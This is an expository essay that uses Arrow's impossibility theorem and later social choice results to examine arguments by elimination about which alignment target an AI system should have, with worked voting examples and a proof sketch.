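# How to read impossibility results about AI alignment in light of social choice theory

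## What are alignment targets, and what can an impossibility theorem say about them?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in ways that fit human intentions, preferences and norms. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a collective decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) observes that alignment becomes a social choice problem once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person. People disagree about how the system should behave, and its developers have to combine their views or choose between them.

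Social choice theory is known largely for its impossibility theorems, each of which proves that no decision procedure can meet all of a particular set of reasonable-looking requirements. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous one in 1951. Some writers on AI use these theorems to argue that most of the things an AI system could align with are impossible or incoherent, so developers must choose the one option left. The strength of this argument depends on what the options are and what the theorems rule out.

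### The candidates

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical question and a normative question. The technical question is how to build a system that reliably follows the values or principles its designers give it, and the normative question is which values or principles they should give it. An alignment target is an answer to the normative question. It is whatever the designers intend the system to align with, such as one user's instructions, a group's preferences or a set of principles.

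Gabriel considers six candidates, most of which fix a problem with the one before. An AI could follow a person's instructions, but literal obedience can go wrong, as it did for King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow the person's expressed intentions, which avoids Midas's problem but fails when people intend harm or have their facts wrong. It could infer revealed preferences from the person's behaviour, but many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, and people also choose things that hurt them or learn to want less because they have never had much. It could follow informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if rational and well informed, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. It could serve the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, but theft is sometimes in the thief's interest. Finally,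 it could follow values, meaning what it morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours this last target, in the form of principles that leave room for personal direction within moral limits. His preferred answer is therefore partly a mixture of the others, so the six options are not mutually exclusive.

He sets most of this out for one person and one AI. With more people, every candidate on the list also raises the question of whose instructions, intentions or interests count. A household assistant that follows instructions can't obey both parents when one tells it to lock the door at ten and the other tells it not to. An assistant that serves the family's interests has to weigh one member's gain against another's loss. This requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgment that one person gains more than another or is better off.

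Gabriel describes three ways of getting from many people to one set of principles. Designers could look for principles that people with different moral outlooks already share, with human rights as the main example. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could collect individual views and combine them, which is the problem social choice theory studies. The impossibility theorems apply most directly to this third method, but they can also apply to the other two, for instance if people vote on which principles to adopt.

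Developers already combine many people's judgments into one score per response when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact* calls the standard approach for frontier models. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often annotators choose one response over the other. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time. Under the usual statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, A's score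 should then exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators always pick A and 40% always pick B.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that such training compresses differing preferences into one behaviour and does not discover a uniquely correct reward. The problem remains in constitutional AI, where a language model replaces the annotators and judges responses using principles that people have written. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone still has to decide who has input on the principles and how to merge their views.

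### Condorcet's cycle

In social choice theory, a preference ranking orders options from best to worst for one person. It covers every pair of options and is transitive, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings of the same options. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any admissible profile into a collective ranking or choice. A condition is a requirement on an aggregation rule, such as never putting B above A when everyone prefers A.

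The most obvious aggregation rule is to decide each pair of options by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose voter 1 ranks three options ABC, voter 2 ranks them BCA, and voter 3 ranks them CAB.

| Pair | Voter 1 (ABC) | Voter 2 (BCA) | Voter 3 (CAB) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
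| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a cycle. Each voter's own ranking is consistent, but whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same other option.

Now suppose the voters are annotators and the options are responses from a chatbot. A reward model can't reproduce the annotators' majority preferences, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. If the annotators judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. A developer looking only at the scores couldn't tell that two-thirds of the annotators agreed on each pair.

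### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Condorcet's profile is enough to prove a small impossibility theorem. Take three voters and three options, and look for an aggregation rule that meets these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile.
- Ordering: it always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Pairwise majority: it puts one option above another whenever most voters do.

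No rule can satisfy unrestricted domain, pairwise majority and ordering together. Unrestricted domain means the rule must handle Condorcet's profile, where pairwise majority produces a cycle, and ordering rules out cycles. Arrow's theorem has the same form, but it replaces pairwise majority with weaker conditions, so it covers far more rules.

In general, an impossibility theorem states that no rule of a certain type meets all of the conditions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. Every rule of that type therefore violates at least one condition, but different rules may violate different ones, and the theorem gives no reason to reject one condition rather than another. A group that runs into the small theorem could give up unrestricted domain, if it has grounds to think its members will never hold preferences like Condorcet's. It could also give up ordering and accept an occasional cycle, or give up pairwise majority.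 Arrow's theorem leaves more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists his five conditions as candidates for relaxing, and adds the option of giving the rule richer information than rankings. Many authors call the conditions axioms, which makes them sound harder to give up than they are. The encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that Arrow himself called them "value judgments".

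Deciding which condition to drop doesn't settle which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the ranked pairs method discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. The three rules pick different winners even though they all drop the same condition of Arrow's, Independence, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two.

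An impossibility theorem also doesn't show how often a rule fails. A rule violates pairwise majority if it goes against the majority on even one profile. In the small theorem, each of the three voters has six possible rankings if nobody declares a tie, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Only twelve of these produce a cycle. They are the six ways of assigning Condorcet's three rankings to the three voters and the six ways of assigning their reversals. Three very different rules, all of which accept every profile and always return a ranking, compare as follows.

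| Rule | Profiles, out of 216, that violate pairwise majority |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority on each pair, and call a three-way tie if there is a cycle | 12 |
| Copy voter 1's ranking | 114 |
| Always answer ABC, whatever the votes | 182 |

Each of these rules breaks a condition, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Anyone choosing between them would, because their failures differ in number and kind. When the majority rule fails, it declares a tie between three options in exactly symmetrical positions, which seems a decent answer, whereas the rule that always answers ABC can overrule a unanimous electorate.

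These counts are not forecasts, because real voters don't draw their rankings at random. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen points out that any decision procedure will give incoherent results on some profiles and not on others. How much incoherence to expect depends on which profiles people actually produce, and no theorem of this kind includes that information.

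### Arguments by elimination

Someone making an eliminative argument about alignment lists the candidate targets, argues that all but one are impossible or incoherent, and concludes that developers must adopt the one that remains. The conclusion follows if the list is complete, the exclusions are sound, and developers have to pick a target.

The approach has a precedent in political science. In 1982, William Riker used Arrow's theorem to argue that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent. In AI, Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) uses theorems by Arrow and Sen to argue that "universal" alignment through RLHF is impossible, and recommends aligning models narrowly with specific groups of users. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects many targets at once, treating them as versions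 of a single flawed idea, an AI that does what a group wants. One reply to the post favors a different target from Mishra's, an AI that follows instructions or one that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from the people in charge of it. The reply favors such an AI on the grounds that it is easier to build and that its builders would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. These may be good predictions, but they don't depend on any impossibility result.

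People usually overstate an impossibility theorem when they describe what it rules out. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes Arrow's result as showing that nobody can coherently define what is best for society without giving up fairness or consistency, or letting one person dictate. Arrow proved something narrower, about rules that take only rankings as input and must satisfy Independence, among other conditions. The broader claim also requires assuming that fairness demands those conditions and that society's best interest must be worked out from rankings alone. People argue for both assumptions, but neither is a theorem.

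In the three-voter example, copying voter 1 goes against the majority on 114 profiles, while majority rule with ties does so on 12. Someone who skips these steps might still argue that because majority rule breaks down on Condorcet's profile, collective preference is incoherent and the group should do what voter 1 wants. This rejects majority rule for breaking a condition that copying voter 1 breaks far more often. It also confuses being unable to meet all the conditions with being impossible, since majority rule with ties gives an answer on every profile.

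Sen gives another reason for caution when only one candidate meets every condition. Theorists who want to single out one aggregation rule keep adding conditions until only one rule satisfies them all. He calls this "something of an exercise in brinkmanship", because one more condition may rule out every candidate and produce an impossibility theorem. For him, the real issue is "the reach and reasonableness of the axioms". The number of alignment targets that remain likewise depends on how many conditions the author imposes, and each condition needs its own defence.

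## What does Arrow's theorem prove?

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all five of his conditions, though each looks mild by itself. With only two options, majority voting meets all five.

### The five conditions

The theorem assumes a fixed set of options and a finite number of people, numbered 1 to n. Person i's ranking is a relation Rᵢ, where x Rᵢ y means i likes x at least as much as y. The ranking may contain ties, so economists call it a weak ordering. If x Rᵢ y holds but y Rᵢ x doesn't, i strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y. An aggregation rule takes a profile, which is the list of everyone's rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ), and returns a collective relation R, whose strict part is P.

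If ties are allowed, three options have 13 weak orderings: six without ties, three with two options tied for first place, three with two tied for last, and one with all three tied. Three people therefore have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles, compared with the 216 counted earlier.

| Condition | Formally | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule returns an R for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of weak orderings | The rule can handle any rankings people turn out to have |
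| Social ordering | R is a weak ordering for every profile the rule accepts | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person d such that, for every x, y and profile, x P y whenever d strictly prefers x to y | No single person's strict preferences always prevail |
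| Independence | If each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, R ranks x against y the same way in both | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two |

The theorem needs all five conditions. For each one there is a rule for three people that breaks it and keeps the other four.

Pairwise majority voting breaks social ordering, because it can produce a cycle. If a committee votes by majority but declines to answer whenever the results don't form a ranking, its rule breaks only unrestricted domain. It gives no ranking for 300 of the 2,197 profiles: the 12 that produce Condorcet's cycle or its reverse, and 288 where ties prevent a ranking, as when A beats B but C ties with both. A rule that always returns the ranking ABC breaks weak Pareto, because it puts A above B even if everyone prefers B. Copying voter 1's ranking breaks non-dictatorship.

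The Borda count violates Independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four options, where a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. One voter ranks them ABCD and two rank them BACD, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A is ahead. The collective ranking of A and B has reversed, even though no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

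It isn't obvious why a group should care about Independence. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought the choice among the survivors should depend only on how people rank the survivors. Under a points system, it may not. Suppose two voters rank four candidates xyzw and a third ranks them zwxy. Candidate x wins, but if y dies and the points are recalculated, x only ties with z, even though every voter ranked y below x. According to the encyclopedia, the case of the dead candidate doesn't quite fit Independence, which compares two different profiles of rankings. When a candidate dies, people's rankings stay the same and the list of available candidates shrinks.

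### The proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof that takes less than a page. It shows that if a rule meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and Independence, one of the voters must be a dictator.

The first step is to show that if every voter ranks B either alone at the top or alone at the bottom, the collective ranking must do so too, even if voters disagree about which. Suppose it didn't. Then there would be two other options, A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now let every voter who doesn't already rank C above A move it there, leaving B where it is. By unrestricted domain, the rule must also rank the options for this new profile. B is still at one end of every voter's ranking, so nobody has changed how they rank A against B or B against C. By Independence, the group still has A at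 least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Social ordering includes transitivity, so A is at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto the group does too, which is a contradiction.

Step 2 shows that one voter's move takes B from last to first in the collective ranking. We start with a profile in which every voter ranks B last, so weak Pareto puts B last in the collective ranking. The voters then move B, one after another, from the bottom of their own rankings to the top, changing nothing else. Unrestricted domain guarantees a collective ranking at each stage. Once every voter has moved B, weak Pareto puts it first. So some voter, called the pivotal voter, is the first whose move lifts B off the bottom of the collective ranking, and by step 1 that move takes B straight to the top.

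The table shows an example with three voters and three options, where voter 2 is pivotal. Voter 1 has already moved B and voter 3 hasn't yet. The third profile is for step 3.

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before voter 2 moves B | BCA | ACB | CAB | B last |
| After voter 2 moves B | BCA | BAC | CAB | B first |
| Voter 2 puts B in the middle | BCA | ABC | CAB | A above B, B above C |

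Step 3 shows that the pivotal voter, voter 2, decides between A and C. In the third profile, everyone ranks A against B just as they did before voter 2 moved B. The group ranked B last then, so by Independence it puts A above B. Everyone ranks B against C just as they did after voter 2 moved B. The group ranked B first then, so by Independence it puts B above C. By social ordering, the group must put A above C. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer C to A, but the argument never used their rankings of A against C, so those could have been anything. By Independence it also doesn't matter where anyone puts B. The group therefore prefers A to C whenever voter 2 does. The same argument works for C over A, and for any other pair that doesn't include B.

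Step 4 shows that the pivotal voter also decides the pairs that include B. Repeating the first three steps with C in B's place identifies a voter who decides every pair that doesn't include C, such as A and B. That voter must be voter 2, because the group went from preferring A to preferring B between the first two profiles, when only voter 2's ranking changed. If someone else decided that pair, the group's preference would have stayed the same. The same reasoning covers B and any other option, since there is always a third option to use in C's place. Voter 2 therefore gets their way on every pair, which non-dictatorship forbids.

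With more voters or more options, only the labels in the proof change. Running the example rules through the table shows which ones depart from the proof and where. In the third profile, which is Condorcet's, pairwise majority puts A above B and B above C, as the proof requires, but it also puts C above A, which breaks social ordering. The cautious committee declines to answer. The Borda count puts A above B in the first profile and produces a three-way tie in the third, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B, so it breaks Independence. The rule that always answers ABC fails at the start of step 2, because it puts B above C when every voter ranks B last. Copying voter 2 is consistent with every step.

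### Who counts as a dictator

Under Arrow's definition, a person is a dictator if, on every profile the rule accepts, the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever that person does. The definition concerns only this match between preferences and does not refer to power. If the dictator is indifferent between two options, other people's rankings can still determine how the group ranks them.

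The encyclopedia shows how misleading the word "dictator" can be with the example of Zelig, a conformist who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is closest. Zelig sits on a committee of three that decides by ordinary pairwise majority. His ranking always matches that of the person next to him, so at most 325 of the 2,197 profiles for three options can arise. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers one option to another, his neighbour does too, and the two of them form a majority, so the committee also prefers that option. This makes Zelig a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he only copies others.

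The example depends on the restricted domain. If every profile is possible, a dictator sometimes disagrees with everyone else and still prevails, which is much closer to the everyday meaning of the word. Non-dictatorship makes most sense alongside unrestricted domain, and Arrow imposed them together. The economist Aanund Hylland objected to using non-dictatorship when only one profile is considered. Someone whose preferences match the group's on a single profile may just have been on the winning side of every vote. Finding a "dictator" on a restricted domain counts as an objection only if that person is also shown to control the outcome.

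### How Arrow took the result

In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow recalls coming to the problem in the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, where people were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The philosopher Olaf Helmer was bothered that game theory gives each player a utility function, even though a country is not an individual. Arrow told him economists had already dealt with this through the "social welfare function" of the economist Abram Bergson, and Helmer asked him to write it up. Arrow tried to do so using only people's rankings. He knew majority voting would give trouble, so he tried other rules, and within a few weeks he had proved that none would work. Independence had seemed natural to him, and he told Kelly he "might have been more disturbed" if he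 had realised how crucial it was.

Arrow first called the result an impossibility theorem. His boss, the economist Tjalling Koopmans, thought the name was too pessimistic, so Arrow published it as the "Possibility Theorem".

Arrow's 1950 version of the theorem had two requirements where the modern version has weak Pareto. The first was that raising an option in people's rankings never lowers it in the group's. The second was that the rule is not "imposed", meaning that no group preference is fixed regardless of what people want. Together with Independence, these requirements imply weak Pareto. Some years later Julian Blau found a mistake in the proof, and Arrow restated the conditions in the 1963 edition of his book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

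Arrow called his conditions value judgments and wrote that they "could be called into question". He defended unrestricted domain by arguing that a group that picks its rule before learning anything about its members' tastes needs a rule that can handle any tastes. A group that knows more can use a rule that covers fewer profiles. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each of them only wants a bigger slice, the rule doesn't need to cover profiles in which someone prefers a smaller one.

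Knowing that people are selfish doesn't always help, though. Arrow imagined two people sharing ten units each of two goods. The first person could get five units of one good and one of the other, or four and two, or three and three, with the rest going to the second person. Moving from any of these divisions to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other, so two completely selfish people could rank the three in any way. Every profile is possible again, so the theorem applies.

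Arrow's result confused some welfare economists because they had been using Bergson's social welfare function since 1938 without running into any impossibility. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* traces the confusion to two different uses of the term "social welfare function". Arrow's function has to produce a collective ranking for every logically possible profile of preferences. Bergson's approach needs a ranking only for the preferences people actually have, so conditions like Independence, which link one profile to another, don't apply to it.

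Arrow concluded that if interpersonal comparisons are excluded, the only satisfactory methods that work for a wide range of profiles are imposed or dictatorial. He excluded these comparisons because he thought they had no meaning. Even so, Arrow himself treated the theorem as a reason to drop one of its conditions. He gave up unrestricted domain because he wanted to keep the others, and a collective ranking would then be possible if people's values were similar enough.

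### What does not follow

The theorem doesn't imply that every rule fails on every profile. Arrow made this point about majority voting in 1950, writing that "the paradox need not occur". If two voters rank three options ABC and the third ranks them CBA, the majority ranking is ABC. With three voters and three options, pairwise majority returns a proper ranking on 1,897 of the 2,197 profiles, and if only those profiles could arise, it would also meet all of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda count breaks Independence only because its answers to two different profiles are inconsistent with each other. Either answer may be fine on its own, so the failure can't be assigned to a single profile.

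It also doesn't follow that all rules are equally bad, just as it didn't for the three rules compared on 216 profiles. Arrow's conditions rule out a dictator but don't require that voters be treated equally, so rules can differ a great deal in ways the theorem doesn't address.

Finally, the theorem doesn't show that collective choice is meaningless. The Borda count gives a committee a definite ranking on every profile, though it violates Independence. Someone could argue that a ranking that violates Independence doesn't deserve to be called the committee's preference. Whether or not that argument is good, Arrow's proof doesn't support it, because the proof takes Independence as a premise.

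## What happened when Arrow's conditions were weakened?

Arrow himself proposed giving up unrestricted domain, which helps only where people's preferences are similar enough. Other economists and philosophers challenged his other assumptions. Some of their changes still gave control to a dictator or a small group. Others do escape the theorem, mostly by using information that Arrow had excluded, but each of those has a drawback.

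### Does a group need a ranking?

*Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) quotes a 1954 article by the economist James Buchanan, who wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility". Buchanan accused Arrow of applying a standard for individual choice to groups. A person whose preferences run in a circle may be confused, but a group isn't a person, so a cycle among majorities needn't mean anything has gone wrong.

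Arrow replied in 1963 that groups have a practical reason to want transitivity, because their choices shouldn't depend on the path they take to reach them. Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It splits the options into smaller sets, picks the best from each, and then picks from those winners. If it starts with {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and it then picks A. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and it then picks B. Whoever divides the options can therefore influence the result.

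Plott's analysis also showed that a group can avoid this problem if its strict preferences are transitive, even if its indifference is not. Individuals have preferences like this too. In a row of a hundred cups of coffee, each with a few more grains of sugar than the one before, someone may not taste the difference between neighboring cups but still taste the difference between the first and the last.

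In 1969 Sen proved that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. One rule that meets them puts an option above another only if everyone strictly prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options CAB and voters 2 and 3 rank them BCA. Everyone prefers C to A, so C goes above A. They disagree about whether B is better than either, so B ties with both. But one dissenter is enough to force a tie. With three voters, three options and no ties in individual rankings, the rule ties all three options on 102 of the 216 profiles. Sen noted that people wouldn't generally find his own example of such a rule attractive.

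No rule of this kind is much better. In 1969, replying to Frederic Schick's proposal to drop the transitivity of indifference, Gibbard proved that every such rule is a "liberum veto oligarchy" (*Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, published in 2014). A fixed set of people, the oligarchs, get their way whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another. If they disagree, the group is indifferent. Under the unanimity rule everyone is an oligarch, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

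Condorcet's profile shows why power concentrates like this. Suppose any two of three voters can impose a strict preference on the group, as under majority rule, and the voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, and voters 1 and 2 put B above C. Since the group's strict preference is transitive, the group must put A above C, but only voter 1 prefers A to C. By Independence, voter 1 can impose that preference against the other two however the voters rank B. More generally, if two sets of people can each impose their preferences, so can the people who belong to both. Everyone together can do so by weak Pareto, and the people who belong to every such set form the oligarchy.

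Blair and Pollak showed in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that Arrow's conditions still imply a dictator when there are at least four options and the group's preferences only have to form a semiorder, which is slightly more than Gibbard required. In a semiorder, each option has a score, and the group strictly prefers one option to another when its score is higher by more than a fixed margin. Suppose two oligarchs rank four options ABCD and CDAB. Both prefer A to B and C to D, so the group does too, and A and C together must outscore B and D together by more than twice the margin. But the oligarchs disagree about A and D, and about C and B, so the group ties both pairs, and neither gap in score can exceed the margin. A and C together can then outscore B and D together by at most twice the margin. Both can't be true, so two people can't both hold a veto.

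None of this refutes Buchanan, who didn't think a group needed a ranking at all. Gibbard's theorem applies to people who give up only part of transitivity. But Buchanan does have to accept Plott's point that, without a ranking, the outcome may depend on the agenda.

### One profile or many?

Independence relates a group's rankings of two options on different profiles. In 1952 the economist Ian Little asked why those rankings should be related at all. If people's tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order". Paul Samuelson made a similar point in defence of Bergson's approach, which needs a ranking only for the preferences people actually have.

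In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems about a single profile. Their theorems replaced Independence with neutrality, which requires that if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the group does too. If the profile is varied enough to contain every possible pattern of preferences over three options, neutrality and weak Pareto imply a dictator. Parks concluded that a Bergson social welfare function must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial. *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) reconstructs the dispute that followed.

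Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about dividing 100 chocolates. Suppose Person 1 has all of them, and an observer thinks it would be better to give one to Person 2. Person 2 favours the change and Person 1 opposes it. They would feel the same way about giving Person 2 all 100, so under neutrality the observer must approve of that too. Samuelson wrote that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

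The chocolates also show how close neutrality is to dictatorship. Suppose each person has 30 chocolates and the rest are in the box. Neutrality requires the same verdict on every change that helps Person 1 and hurts Person 2. The verdict can't be a tie. If it were, 40 and 20 would be as good as 30 each, and so would 41 and 21. Those two divisions would be equally good, although both people prefer the second. So the observer must always side with Person 1 or always side with Person 2.

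Neutrality isn't obviously right in politics either. Robert Pollak, who gave the single-profile theorem its clearest form, pointed out that under neutrality, jurors who can elect a foreman over the others' opposition can also convict a defendant over the others' opposition.

In 1976 Kemp and Ng called the condition reasonable. In 1977 they said they were claiming only that it expressed the idea that nothing but individual rankings should count, not that it was reasonable. In 1982 they offered a proof that it did express this idea, but the proof used a version of Independence as an extra premise. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the proof needs this premise by describing a rule that uses only individual rankings, meets weak Pareto and treats everyone alike, but violates neutrality.

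Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing ten apples and ten oranges. Ann is always willing to give up two oranges for an apple, and Bob is always willing to give up two apples for an orange. For each person, the rule finds the fraction of the whole stock that they would like as much as their own share. It then ranks divisions by the lower of the two fractions.

| Division | Ann's fraction | Bob's fraction | Lower fraction |
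|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the apples, Bob gets the oranges | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Each gets five apples and five oranges | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann gets ten apples and five oranges, Bob gets five oranges | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first division ranks highest. The fractions are amounts of fruit, so nobody had to measure how much pleasure Ann and Bob get from it. The rule compares the two people by their shares rather than their utilities, a possibility Parks had overlooked. Arrow accepted in 1983 that non-dictatorial Bergson functions exist.

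Samuelson was therefore right that the theorems didn't refute welfare economics, but he defended it badly. He kept insisting that only one profile mattered. Sen pointed out that Samuelson also said the profile "could be any one", which amounts to an unrestricted domain with no conditions linking the profiles. For years Samuelson also praised Arrow's Independence while ridiculing neutrality, even though Arrow's proof uses Independence to reach a form of neutrality, in the step showing that a voter who decides one pair of options decides every pair. He didn't clearly reject Independence until 1987.

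Bergson and Samuelson never specified the form of their social welfare function, and Fleurbaey and Mongin call it useless for policy without that detail. The fruit rule gives definite answers because it adds a view about fairness, which people can dispute.

### The dispute over Independence

Arrow meant his example of the dead candidate to show that only the surviving candidates should matter. Fleurbaey and Mongin object that he asserted this without arguing for it. Some well-established voting rules give results that depend on the list of candidates, and Arrow didn't explain why that makes them unreasonable. In 1963 Arrow added that nobody can observe people's preferences about options that aren't available. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) blames this kind of thinking on logical positivism, a philosophy that ties meaning to what can be observed. He considers Independence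 an unfortunate idea.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that Arrow's defenders equivocate on the word "irrelevant". The encyclopedia illustrates his point with the US presidential election of 2000. Preferences about Abraham Lincoln shouldn't affect whether the public prefers Al Gore to George W. Bush, since Lincoln wasn't running. But Independence also excludes preferences about Ralph Nader, who was running. Voters' opinions of Nader were as observable as their opinions of Gore, so Arrow's point about observation doesn't justify ignoring them. By 1967 Arrow himself considered the condition "stricter than desirable", because preferences about unavailable options might help in comparing people.

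A better argument for Independence is that it prevents vote-splitting. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to C, and B wins. Then A enters the race and becomes the first choice of 15 of B's supporters. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, C now beats B by 45 votes to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, agrees that Independence prevents this, but argues that a weaker condition would too. He also objects that Independence prevents a voting rule from taking into account how strongly people feel.

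Maskin's weaker condition lets the collective ranking of two options depend on how many other options each voter places between them. Someone who ranks five candidates between B and C presumably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks B and C next to each other. Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies this condition along with several further axioms, which nearly all rules in use satisfy. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences shouldn't matter too much. The further axioms are essential, since other rules also satisfy the weaker condition, as *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows.

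The Borda count thus escapes Arrow's theorem, but the number of options between two candidates is a crude measure of intensity. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Now C joins the race. The first three voters rank the candidates ABC and the other two rank them BCA. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by 7 points to 6. The two voters who put C between B and A may really have stronger feelings about A, but C could also be a near-copy of B whom B's party nominated to produce this result.

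The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the encyclopedia's example, a voter lifts A, their favourite, into the lead by moving B from second place to last. The voter would have a reason to do this even without a change of opinion. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who supported the same method centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear an oath and strip themselves of all sins.

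Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a different replacement for Independence, which he credits to Bengt Hansson and Elisha Pazner. Under his condition, the collective ranking of two options can depend both on how people rank those two and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them. He wants this information to judge fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If neither would rather have the other's basket, the division is free of envy.

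Suppose we take an apple and an orange from Bob and give them to Ann. As long as each wants more for themselves, Ann will favour this and Bob will oppose it, whatever their tastes. But their tastes can determine which of the two divisions is envy-free, so a rule that favours envy-free divisions should reverse its ranking when the envy-free division changes. Independence forbids this, because neither person has changed how they rank the two divisions. Fleurbaey's condition allows it, and the rule based on fractions of the total stock meets that condition too.

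Fleurbaey and Maniquet acknowledge in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* that this approach involves comparing different people's indifference curves, which show the bundles a person finds equally good, and that the ranking may depend to some extent on what is feasible. The approach also helps little with elections. If voters rank a few candidates and no voter finds any two equally good, Fleurbaey's condition is identical to Arrow's, and the impossibility returns.

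### Measuring how much people care

Rankings don't show whether someone slightly or strongly prefers A to B. In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's framework so that each person gives every option a number, called its utility, and a rule turns these numbers into a collective ranking. Sen could then study what happens under different assumptions about which features of the numbers are meaningful.

The table assigns utilities to the voters in Condorcet's profile.

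| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 | 3 |

Majority voting produces a cycle, but adding up utilities, as a classical utilitarian would, gives the ranking CBA. Ranking the options by the utility of whoever is worst off under each, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, gives BCA. Both utility-based rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions once those conditions are restated for utilities.

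These answers depend on comparing the voters' numbers with one another. Suppose each person's numbers show how their own preferences differ in strength, but nobody can say how one person's unit compares with another's. Multiplying all of voter 1's utilities by ten would then represent the same preferences, but A's sum would become 66, against 60 for B and 47 for C, so A would win. Dividing voter 3's utilities by ten instead would make B the winner. Any of the three options can win, depending on an arbitrary choice of units.

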